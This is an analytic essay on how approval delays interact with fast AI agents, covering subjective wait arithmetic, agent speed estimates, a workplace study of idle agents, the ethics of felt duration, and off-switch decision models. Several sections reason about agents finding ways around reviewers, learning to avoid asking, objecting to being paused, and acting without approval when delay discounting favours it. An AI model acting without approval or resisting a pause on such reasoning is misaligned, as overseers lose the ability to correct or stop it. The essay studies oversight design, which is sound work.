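# Waiting for human approval when an AI agent thinks thousands of times faster than people

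## How a short human delay becomes months of machine time

Human approval is a standard way to keep an AI agent under control. Before the agent takes certain steps, such as sending money or changing a system that other people rely on, it asks a person for approval and waits for the answer. Suppose an agent does a thousand hours of human-equivalent thinking per hour, and the person answers two hours later, after a meeting and two other requests. That is prompt by most office standards, but in that time the agent could have done 2,000 hours of thinking, which is 83 days without a break, or about a year's work for an employee on a forty-hour week.

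What an agent loses by waiting, and what it might do to avoid the loss, depends on how it works. The agents companies sell today are language-model agents. Each is a language model (a system that has learned to continue text) that a program calls in a loop, with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model computes only when the program calls it, so an agent with nothing else to do while it waits isn't running. A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would be an artificial general intelligence, able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can, with learning and motivation algorithms that resemble those of the human brain. It would presumably keep thinking while it waited, as a person would, unless someone stopped it.

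Both would get at least part of their motivation from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system tries an action and receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Because designers score outcomes instead of listing the right actions, the system picks up whatever habits happened to come before high scores, including habits no designer had in mind. Most versions also discount rewards, counting them for less the later they arrive. Developers of language models apply reinforcement learning after a longer stage of training on text, and the model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works for a customer. A brain-like AGI would keep learning on the job, so a week of slow answers could change how it behaves the week after.

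### The conversion

A check-in is one exchange in which the agent asks and a reviewer, the person with authority over the action, approves, refuses or amends. Two numbers describe the wait. The speed ratio, k, is how many hours of human-equivalent thinking the agent does in one hour of clock time. The review delay, L, is the clock time from the agent's request to the human's answer, including time in the queue. Then

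subjective wait = k × L

Subjective time here measures how much thinking the agent could do during a delay, whether or not the agent experiences the delay or spends it thinking.

| Speed ratio (k) | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 hours | 3.3 days | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 6.9 days | 11 months | 8.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 69 days | 9.1 years | 82 years |
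| 1,000,000 | 116 days | 19 years | 913 years | 8,200 years |

A person needs about ten seconds to read one line and click a button. Eight hours is a night's sleep, and three days is a long weekend or the time a committee takes to decide. Dividing a month by k gives the clock time in which the agent experiences a subjective month, which is about 44 minutes at k = 1,000 and 4.4 minutes at k = 10,000. An ordinary reader reads roughly a thousand words in 4.4 minutes. So at k = 10,000, the agent waits a subjective month for a reviewer to read a two-page request, even if the reviewer has an empty queue and starts at once.

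### Fast minds in Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it speed superintelligence, meaning a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. His simplest example, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that thinks as that brain would, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, close to the 913 years in the table. Bostrom then imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches fall for "several hours". A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so at 10,000 times human speed the fall would seem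 to last about an hour and a quarter. A human reviewer would be similarly slow relative to a fast agent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes his suggestion that such a mind might deal with the slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) works out what a society of emulations, or "ems", would look like. He takes the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times it. His typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed. If a kilo-em keeps running through a two-hour review, its owner therefore pays as much as for 2,000 hours at human speed. Hanson also, in effect, uses the conversion above to work out how close together ems must live. Kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about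 15 kilometres of one another. Light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, close to a human reaction time. A two-hour review is 72 million times as long as that round trip.

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg argues that ordinary computing has the same problem, even without emulated brains. He calls the shrinking of the time a computational task takes "time compression". He points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, so problems come from whatever doesn't speed up. He distinguishes two gaps. A "cybernetic gap" is a difference in speed between a computation and whatever is supposed to control it. The idea comes from control theory. Someone with slow reactions oversteers a boat because each correction responds to a position the boat has already left. An "ethical gap"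 is a difference in speed between a computation and the human world that has to set its goals. Working out what a system should aim at takes deliberation, which still happens at human speed.

A slow check-in can involve either gap. There is a cybernetic gap when the system has changed since the agent asked for approval, so the reviewer may be approving a change based on outdated information. There is an ethical gap when the reviewer understands the situation but needs time, perhaps two days, to decide whether the plan is fair to the people it affects. Better monitoring tools would narrow the cybernetic gap but do little for the ethical one. Sandberg's example is the drone pilot, who becomes the slowest part of the system as the rest speeds up, and limits its performance most. Responsible judgement takes time, yet the pilot is blamed both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions.

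Sandberg also argues that when computation speeds up, a given interval has more uses, so wasting it is a greater loss. And because an interaction can go no faster than its slowest participant, fast systems may have a reason to deal mostly with other fast systems and limit their contact with people. Engineers already design software to make as few requests as possible to its slow components. Sandberg's paper is conceptual, though. It gives a reason to expect fast agents to avoid slow reviewers, but doesn't report any cases of them doing so.

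### How large is k?

All of this depends on k being large, but the popular argument for that is a bad one. People reason that machines think at least ten million times faster because a processor ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses in the brain fire between one and a hundred times a second.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that clock speed is misleading because nothing useful happens in one tick. On the A100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, fetching a number from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next cache takes 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical large model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications, and every layer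 needs the output of the one before. The model therefore needs about 200 multiplications in a row, or 20 milliseconds, to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. This limits it to about 50 tokens a second in sequence, which the post calls "not too far from human reading speed".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same two frequencies but reach a very different number in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site. A fast neuron fires a hundred times a second, and between two spikes a transistor can switch about ten million times. If doing the work of one spike takes a thousand switches, each depending on the last, the machine is still 10,000 times faster than the brain. They think a thousand is generous, but they note that it covers only passing on a spike and omits the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. No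 agreed estimate exists for that computation, though they would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand switches.

I don't think these two arguments conflict.

The post on clock speed describes how existing models run on existing chips, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe what physics would allow on purpose-built hardware. A comment under the post estimates that such hardware, with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion weights, would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, the A100's successor. Another commenter objects that at very large sizes the speed of light would force the clock to slow down, and the first replies that designers would spread the work over many small chips. The first commenter also concedes that nobody is likely to build it because slower systems that share hardware earn more per chip, which is close to Hanson's point about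 the price of speed.

Models have since passed the ceiling of 50 tokens a second. The same comment thread gives rough speeds of about one word a second for a quick typist and perhaps 20 for a model at 50 tokens a second, a ratio of 20. The table below applies that ratio to speeds from 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* covers two models on ordinary services, though the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The faster entries run on specialised chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* announces a service on Cerebras chips, and OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* lists it at up to 14 times the standard speed, for a select group of customers. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports an independently verified speed for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot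 AI, of 23 times the median provider's. The top figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) and is for a much smaller model on an Nvidia rack that served one request at a time.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 52 | about 20 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (max) | 79 | about 30 | Artificial Analysis |
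| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | about 300 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | about 400 | VentureBeat |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | about 1,400 | Tom's Hardware |

Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second on the same small model, a figure its vice-president said on stage was self-reported. Nvidia did not say how the rack would perform with a trillion-parameter model.

The third column is only a rough estimate of k. People think faster than they type, and measured against reading speed, the ordinary services would be only a few times faster than a person. But an expert may spend an hour thinking about a single sentence. A model may also write pages of reasoning to settle something that a person sees at a glance, and those tokens inflate its apparent speed. A fair guess for k is 5 to 30 for agents in ordinary use and the low hundreds for a strong model on the fastest hardware.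 The opening case, at k = 1,000, is somewhat faster than that. None of these measurements comes near 10,000 for a capable model.

Even when k is in the low hundreds, ordinary working habits can leave an agent waiting a long time. OpenAI says its researchers launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning, and it expects the faster service to fit several such rounds into a working day. If an agent at k = 300 finishes at midnight and has to wait until 8 a.m. for a decision, the eight-hour delay amounts to 100 subjective days.

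### One fast mind and many parallel ones

A thousand copies of an agent at human speed do as much thinking per hour as one agent at k = 1,000. People often call both "fast", but they are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of finding a fact on the internet: one person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. According to Sandberg, how much parallel work helps depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up N numbers takes one processor about N steps, but N processors need only about log N, because they can add pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs. Calculating the orbits of three bodies that attract one another can't be sped up this way, since each moment depends on the last. A language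 model writing a single text must also work in sequence, and providers get most of their volume by serving many texts at once.

The operator loses 2,000 hours' worth of thinking during a two-hour approval delay, whether one fast agent waits or a thousand slow ones do. But each slow copy has at most two hours to think of a way around the reviewer. The copies could share that search if it splits into parts, though they would gain little if it depends on one long chain of reasoning.

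Running more copies in parallel increases L when they share a reviewer. If a thousand copies each send a request and the reviewer spends five minutes on each, the last answer arrives after 83 hours of uninterrupted work. The formula multiplies L by k, so at k = 20, a speed already commercially available, the last copy's subjective wait is 69 days.

### When approval is the slow step

An agent has to wait for the physical world as well as for people. Sandberg describes the physical world as sluggish to a fast controller, because motors take time to respond and a sensor that samples very quickly catches so little light or sound in each interval that noise drowns out the signal. Chemical reactions and deliveries also take just as long however fast the agent thinks.

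A little arithmetic shows when the reviewer matters. Let a job need T hours of human-equivalent thinking, P hours of physical processes and n check-ins, one after another with nothing else going on meanwhile. It then takes

clock time = T/k + P + nL

As k grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the others stay the same. The same reasoning underlies Amdahl's law, under which the sequential part of a task limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

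A software job with T = 2,000, no physical work and a single two-hour check-in needs 200 hours of thinking at k = 10, and the wait for approval adds 1 per cent to that. At k = 1,000 the thinking also takes two hours, so the wait is half the job, and at k = 10,000 it is 91 per cent. Ten check-ins at k = 1,000 would also bring it to 91 per cent. If the job also includes a laboratory culture that needs two weeks to grow, then with one check-in at k = 1,000 it takes 340 hours, and the wait for approval is only 0.6 per cent of that. An agent trying to finish such a job sooner would gain more from a faster-growing culture than from a faster approval.

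Approval therefore accounts for most of the wait mainly in digital work, such as programming, mathematics, trading and administering online systems. Even there, P is seldom zero. Sandberg notes that finding a program's bugs takes testing time proportional to the average time between failures. Faults appear quickly in a fast program that runs by itself, but a program that depends on users or the outside world may go weeks between failures, however fast the agent that wrote it.

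## Whether the agent feels the wait, and what pausing it changes

The product k × L measures an amount of thinking, which isn't enough to determine how bad a delay is. Slow approval can cause four problems: the agent may experience the delay as a very long time, its work stops, its knowledge of the outside world goes out of date, and its plans or values may have changed by the time the answer comes. Only some of these problems grow with the agent's speed, and pausing the agent removes only part of the total harm.

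### Four costs of one delay

If the agent runs throughout the two-hour review and experiences anything at all, the wait could feel as long as 83 days at k = 1,000, compared with 20 hours at k = 10.

Work not done is harder to measure. The thinking the agent could have done also grows with k, from 20 hours to 2,000, but the job finishes two hours late in both cases. A customer who needed it by Tuesday evening notices only that delay. The value of the 2,000 lost hours depends on what the agent would have done with them, and extra thinking about a single job usually helps less and less.

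Information about the outside world ages in clock time, however fast the agent thinks. A supplier's price that is good until noon expires at noon, and after a two-hour review the agent's information is two hours old. A great deal can change in those two hours if many other fast agents are at work, but that depends on how fast they are, and a slow agent waiting among them would have the same problem.

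Plans and values change as the agent thinks and learns, so this problem grows with k if the agent keeps running. After weeks of further thought, it may prefer a different plan from the one the reviewer is considering.

| Cost | If the agent keeps running | If someone suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt wait | Grows with k, if the agent experiences anything | None |
| Work not done | Lost thinking grows with k, less whatever useful work it finds; the job is late by L | Lost thinking grows with k; the job is late by L |
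| Outdated information | Depends on clock time, and the agent can look again | Depends on clock time, and the agent can't look until it resumes |
| Changed plans or values | Grows with k | None, unless someone alters the agent |

### What a language-model agent does while it waits

Language-model agents are in the right-hand column by default. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how developers build agents that appear to work around the clock but spend most of their time asleep, using no tokens. An event wakes the agent, which works for a while, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep. Events from every source go into an inbox, usually a database table, and a background program picks them up. A reviewer's approval can be one of these events.

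When the approval arrives, the program adds it to the saved transcript directly after the request and calls the model. Unless the program also adds the time, the model receives the same input after ten seconds as after three days. The model isn't running during the wait, so there is no computation that could experience it as long or short.

A developer can accidentally give the model a record of the wait. If the program wakes the model every minute to check for an answer and keeps every check in the transcript, the model resumes work after an eight-hour night with a record of 480 checks. The model can also learn from a single timestamp that three days have passed. Language models learn from human writing, and people who write after waiting three days for an answer are often impatient, so a model might imitate them and treat the delay as a reason to go ahead without approval. This conjecture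 doesn't require the model to feel the wait, and a developer could test it by changing only the timestamp.

A suspended agent may not resume as the same agent, either. Its continuity lies mostly in its saved files and transcript, and an operator may replace the underlying model while a request is pending. The new model might evaluate the old one's plan differently, so the plan can change even if the agent does no thinking during the wait. The chance of this depends on the operator's upgrade schedule, not on k.

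### What a brain-like AGI might do

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how motivation might work in a brain-like AGI. He divides the brain into two parts. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world over a lifetime. It generates thoughts and plans and learns to predict how the Steering Subsystem will react to them, so a plan can become attractive or unpleasant before the person carries it out. In this way people come to want money, although nobody is born with a drive for it.

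In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem and training would fill the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks the programmers could leave out many human drives but would probably need something like curiosity, because a system without it would not explore enough to become generally capable.

Everything below about approval queues is inferred from his account. Programmers often build curiosity into a learning system by rewarding it for encountering things it can't yet predict. An agent at k = 1,000 that can only watch a request marked "pending" would soon predict its surroundings perfectly, and this reward would stop. Over the following subjective weeks, thoughts and actions that promised something new would become relatively more attractive. This would affect the agent's behavior as boredom does, whether or not the agent felt bored. It also suggests a simple remedy, which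 is to let the agent spend the time on a library or an unsolved problem, much as a mathematician with a good problem can wait a long time without minding much.

Pausing the agent matters more for what it learns than for whether it gets bored. A brain-like AGI that keeps running during the review goes on adjusting what it wants, guided only by its built-in drives and its own thoughts, because it gets no feedback from the people it works for during those 83 subjective days. If those drives are a poor match for what its owners want, a long wait gives the mismatch time to affect its plans. The AGI could also come to associate requesting approval with the unpleasant wait that follows, which would make it less inclined to ask next time.

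None of this has to happen, though, because the operator of a brain-like AGI could stop it between request and answer.

### The idle agents at Anthropic

The best figures on how long present agents wait come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's staff work with agents. They used employment records, usage data, surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Claude spent about 80 per cent of interactive session time waiting for a person. An interactive session is one in which an employee directs the agent rather than leaving it to run by itself.

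For the 80 per cent of the time that a session is idle, it is a saved transcript, and the model isn't running on it. If Claude experiences anything, it does so in the other 20 per cent.

The figure doesn't measure approval delay either. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes the agents as pausing for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, so an agent that has finished its task also counts as waiting. The study counts elapsed time, so the total presumably includes hours when people are in meetings, at lunch or in bed. Suppose an agent works for four hours of an eight-hour day and its session stays open until the next morning. It has been idle for 20 of 24 hours, or 83 per cent, even if the employee answered every approval request within a minute.

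For the company, the 80 per cent does limit what faster models can achieve. If Claude did its share of the work instantly, the sessions would get only 20 per cent shorter. If it doubled its speed and people answered no faster, the idle share would rise to 89 per cent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Keeping an agent busy may matter less than keeping a factory machine busy, because a paused agent uses no tokens and the chips can serve another customer while it waits. The company loses progress on one job but wastes little computing.

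Wilmers and colleagues also found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour their employees worked. Financial Express gives the ratio in the research organisations as 19 to one. Both ratios add up the hours of many agents and don't measure speed, so an employee with six agents working side by side reaches six to one even if each agent is no faster than a person. To get the equivalent hours of human thinking, multiply the agent-hours by k. At k = 20, six agent-hours would equal 120 hours of human thinking for each hour the employee works.

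All these agents share one person's attention, which Wilmers and colleagues call the bottleneck on what the agents can produce. Hochstein highlights the study's estimate that marketing and communications staff, reading 250 words a minute, would need 12 hours to read everything their agents write in a week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. An engineer who has to check even a small part of that output will be slow to answer.

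The agents do little to help the engineer choose which one to answer first. One engineer in the study complained that they raise trivial requests with the same urgency as emergencies. Hochstein sees this as a failure of teamwork, because the agents have no good model of what the engineer is doing. It also means a reviewer can't use the tone of a request to judge how serious a delay would be.

The study also gives an example of information ageing faster. Financial Express reports that code commits (saved changes to a program) rose about 5.1 times per engineer between December 2025 and May 2026. If the number of engineers on a shared program stayed the same, then however fast the agent itself ran, a two-hour wait in May would bring it back to about five times as many changes as in December.

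### Does a fast mind's waiting count for more?

Suppose an agent does keep running while it waits and finds the wait unpleasant. Philosophers disagree about whether 83 subjective days of this are worse than two hours of it.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a principle of subjective rate of time, under which subjective length is what counts when the length of an experience matters morally in itself. They ask how long a prison sentence should be for an uploaded human mind that runs much faster than a brain. At k = 1,000, four years by the clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would pass in a day and a half. Under this principle, if a fast agent suffers while it waits, the reviewer's moral reason to respond quickly grows stronger as k increases.

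The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks people are too confident that the felt duration of an experience changes how good or bad it is. *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) argues that no existing account of felt duration makes this plausible. His summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, goes through the main candidates. Felt duration can't just be a belief about how much time has passed, since a five-minute pain gets no worse if the sufferer thinks it lasted six. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips hold that an event feels longer when more conscious thought accompanies it, which comes close to describing an agent at high k watching a person read. Mogensen finds their theory plausible but sees no reason why the speed of someone's thoughts relative to outside events should in itself make a pain worse.

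Another theory, which dates back to Karl Ernst von Baer and was revived by Carla Merino-Rajme, is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it contains more of them. Mogensen can think of only one good reason to care about the number of frames. If pain comes in short bursts with gaps between them, packing the bursts closer together fills more of the clock time with pain. But in that case the pain is worse because it takes up more objective time, not because it feels longer.

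The most common objection to Mogensen's view is that a simulated mind can't tell if it is run on a computer twice as fast, so its pain must be just as bad even though it lasts half as long by the clock. Mogensen replies that one experience can be worse than another even if the subject can't tell them apart. He suggests that two experiences are indistinguishable if every instant of one can be paired with an instant of the other that feels exactly the same. A steady pain lasting two seconds is surely worse than the same pain lasting one second, yet the two pass this test, because the instant at time t in the shorter pain pairs with the instant at 2t in the longer one.

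Readers of the summary challenged this step. One objected that the same kind of pairing would make the numbers from 0 to 1 indistinguishable from those from 0 to 2. Mogensen replied that his test also requires the paired instants to feel alike. Another reader questioned whether experience is continuous, arguing that a digital mind moves through a series of separate states, and that if welfare is the sum over those states, the same series contains the same welfare at any speed. Mogensen answered that even if time comes in smallest units, those units need not match the steps of a computation, so a slower clock could spread the same computation over more units of time.

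I find the objection about clock speed the hardest to dismiss. A commenter noted that slowing a processor's clock only lengthens the pauses between steps and doesn't slow the signals themselves. Such a pause seems to matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, the slower simulation contains the same pain with longer gaps, and Mogensen's comparison with a continuous two-second pain doesn't apply.

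Jason Schukraft, who studied animals, had estimated a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Mogensen prefers a figure between 10 and 30 per cent, though he says his view isn't stable. He also allows that faster experience might bring other changes that do matter, such as more intense pain. For digital minds, he recommends giving much less extra weight to speed.

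The dispute bears on what owners owe an agent, but it matters less than it seems for predicting what the agent will do. Even if Mogensen is right that a two-hour wait contains only two hours' worth of suffering, an agent at k = 1,000 can still do 2,000 hours' worth of thinking about how to end the wait. How motivated it is to end it depends on its drives and training.

### Pausing and slowing

Pausing the agent removes any felt wait on either view, because a paused agent has no experience to measure. If the agent values a result less the more thinking it does before the result arrives, pausing also prevents that loss of value. The agent's plans and values don't change during the pause, and it can't spend 2,000 hours looking for a way around the reviewer.

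Pausing an agent while it waits for approval helps if the agent is impatient because it cares about its own subjective time, but not if its goal depends on clock time. If an agent with a five o'clock deadline sends a request at three and is paused until half past four, it feels no wait but has only half an hour left to finish. The agent decides whether to ask before the pause begins, so if it foresees this, it has a reason not to ask. The same applies to other goals that depend on the clock, such as selling before a price falls.

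Pausing the agent does not make the owner less impatient, because the job is still late and the owner can see a fast, expensive system doing nothing. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee from the study who described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. People under that kind of pressure can remove an approval step without any help from the agent, so pausing the agent may protect the check-in only from the agent itself.

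A paused agent also can't notice that its request has become pointless. If the supplier withdraws the offer ten minutes into the review, a running agent could cancel the request and spare the reviewer the work. Operators could partly restore this ability with timers, which Anthropic includes among the basic parts of an always-on agent. The agent might wake every ten minutes, check whether its request still makes sense, and sleep again. The runs would have to be very short, because twelve one-minute runs during a two-hour review would give an agent at k = 1,000 a total of 200 subjective hours, or five working weeks.

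The alternative is to slow the agent down. At k = 1 it would wait two hours as a person does, and it could watch for changes and answer the reviewer's questions at the reviewer's pace. If the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, as Hanson assumes, those two hours would cost the agent's owner about a thousandth as much as at full speed.

The ethical dispute affects whether to slow the agent down while it waits. Suppose the agent finds waiting unpleasant. Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, slowing it from k = 1,000 to k = 1 during a two-hour wait cuts the unpleasantness from 83 days to two hours. If only clock time counts, the unpleasantness lasts two hours either way, and slowing the agent achieves nothing. Slowing it could even do harm if it has a fixed amount of unpleasant thinking to get through, because thinking that takes two hours at k = 1,000 would take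 83 days at k = 1.

How the operator slows the agent may matter too. The operator could run it at full speed for a thousandth of the time and stop it for the rest. By Mogensen's reasoning about bursts of pain, this should be much better than running it slowly and continuously, since far less of the two hours would contain any pain. An operator who can't settle the philosophical questions can avoid most of the problem by stopping the agent completely.

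### Whether the agent would object to a pause

An agent might not want to be paused even if it doesn't experience the pause. Many people dread general anaesthesia even though they feel nothing under it, partly because they can't respond to anything that happens and might not wake up.

An agent with goals in the outside world could have similar reasons. While it is suspended, it can't protect its work or correct a misunderstanding. Other agents may keep running, and at k = 1,000 a rival gains 83 days of thinking during a two-hour review. The operator may also use the pause to change the agent's goals, or decide never to restart it. How much the agent objects to a pause should therefore depend on how far it trusts the operator to restart it. An agent could have these reasons without having feelings, as long as it can predict how being switched off would affect its plans.

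An agent whose only goal is to do the present task as instructed has much less reason to object to being paused, particularly if its instructions include waiting for approval. To the agent, the answer seems to arrive immediately. A curious brain-like AGI might prefer a pause to what feels like weeks of watching a queue, since it would resume with an answer and two hours of news.

Another inference from Byrnes's account is that experience would shape the agent's reaction to being paused. A suspended system learns nothing during a pause, so it can learn about pausing only from what happens just before and after. If it usually resumes with a clear answer and continues its work, it has little reason to become averse to pauses. If it often resumes to find its project cancelled or its goals rewritten, it could learn to dislike making the request that leads to the pause, even though it felt nothing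 during the pause itself.

Operators can do something about this by saving the agent's state reliably and restarting it promptly. They can't promise to restart it unchanged, because the review exists to let a person refuse the plan, amend it or stop the agent altogether.

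## When acting now beats asking

An agent that needs approval can ask and wait, act without approval, or drop the action. Even an agent that wants exactly what its reviewer wants has to choose among these. The standard model of that choice strongly favours asking, but it leaves out the delay in getting an answer, and including that delay can reverse the result.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering one action on behalf of a person. The action is worth U to her. She knows U, while the robot is trying to maximise it but is unsure of its value. The robot can act at once without asking her. It can propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

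A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the off switch if U is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets U when U is positive and zero when it is negative, while a robot that acts gets U either way. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

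Even a very confident robot can do better by asking. Suppose it gives an action a 99 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 1 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 on average. Asking is worth 0.99, because the person would veto the harmful case.

This only works if the robot treats her decision about the off switch as evidence of what she wants, because otherwise it learns nothing by waiting. It also assumes that asking takes no time or effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022) drop that assumption in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an AI learns what a person wants by working with them. The person has to put effort into reviewing the proposal, and the AI has to wait while she thinks, so the best policy sometimes includes acting on an uncertain plan without asking. They don't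 think this is always bad, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

### Adding the delay

Let the action do good worth V with probability p, and harm worth H otherwise. The reviewer always answers correctly, but only after a delay that multiplies the value of the result by d, a number between 0 and 1. Then

acting now = pV − (1 − p)H

asking = d × pV

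so the agent should ask when

(1 − p)H > (1 − d)pV

The left side is the average harm that a correct refusal prevents, and the right side is the value a good action loses during the wait.

With the earlier values of V = 1, H = 10 and p = 0.99, the left side is 0.1 and acting is worth 0.89. In this example, the reviewer answers after eight hours and the agent discounts results by 5 per cent for each subjective year it waits. At k = 1,000, the review takes 11 subjective months and d is about 0.954, so asking is worth 0.945 and the agent asks. At k = 10,000, the review takes nine subjective years and d is about 0.63, so asking is worth 0.62 and the agent acts. The agent switches from asking to acting near k = 2,270, where the wait is a little over two subjective years.

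If the agent instead discounts by 5 per cent per calendar year, waiting eight hours for approval reduces the value of the result by about 0.005 per cent. This loss doesn't depend on how fast the agent thinks, so the agent asks at any speed. It would wait up to two calendar years for a review.

| Speed ratio (k) | Value of asking, subjective discounting | Agent asks if the chance of harm is above | Value of asking, calendar discounting | Agent asks if the chance of harm is above |
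|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 1 in 21,000 | 0.990 | 1 in 214,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.945 | 1 in 220 | 0.990 | 1 in 214,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 1 in 28 | 0.990 | 1 in 214,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 1 in 11 | 0.990 | 1 in 214,000 |

An agent that runs a million times faster than humans and discounts over its own subjective time gains no more from asking than from doing nothing. It therefore acts whenever acting is better than doing nothing, which with these numbers means whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 11.

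So the choice of clock matters more than speed. When k rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, an agent on the calendar clock behaves the same, while an agent on the subjective clock goes from asking about a 1 per cent risk to ignoring a 9 per cent risk. Which clock an agent uses depends on its training, though pausing the agent stops the subjective clock and brings d back to 1.

### Lost output and bad answers

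Calendar discounting removes the agent's impatience, but a faster agent still loses more thinking while it sits idle. At k = 10,000, it loses 80,000 hours of thinking during an eight-hour review. Asking gains about 0.1V in the example, so it stops being worthwhile once an hour of the agent's thinking is worth more than 1.25 millionths of V, or $1.25 if the action is worth a million dollars. The threshold is higher if the agent has other work to do during the review.

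Waiting for one person's answer can also hold up other people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, software assistants that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that left a decision to its user waited until the user replied, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. After the developers told the assistants to act by themselves if five minutes passed without a reply, one cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

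A five-minute limit ignores H, so it treats cancelling a meeting like any other decision. Scerri and his co-authors replaced it with a calculation much like the rule above, which weighs the expected quality of each party's decision against the harm caused by waiting, which rises until some deadline. They also let the assistants gain time, for example by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes. They report that the new version made sensible decisions over several months of continuous use.

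The rule also assumes a reviewer who is always right. Freedman and Gleave consider a person who wrongly refuses a good plan 10 per cent of the time. In the running example, this reduces the value of asking from 0.99 to 0.891 before counting any delay, barely above the 0.89 from acting. With subjective discounting at k = 1,000, the value of asking falls to 0.85, so an agent that would have asked a perfect reviewer acts instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an extreme case: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They show that an agent has more reason to defer the less certain it is and the more closely the person's decisions track the action's real value.

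Mistakes about p can also cause the opposite problem. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a robot that has failed at something and can try a repair or ask a person one question. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, its average loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80 per cent, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 6 lowers the accuracy at which the robot should stop asking from 82 to 24 per cent. At a penalty of 10, it should never ask.

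That calculation uses the robot's real accuracy, which the robot may overestimate. Suppose the agent in the running example puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent. At k = 10,000, with subjective discounting, it acts and expects 0.89. Acting yields 0.45 on average, while asking would have yielded 0.59 even after a wait of nine subjective years.

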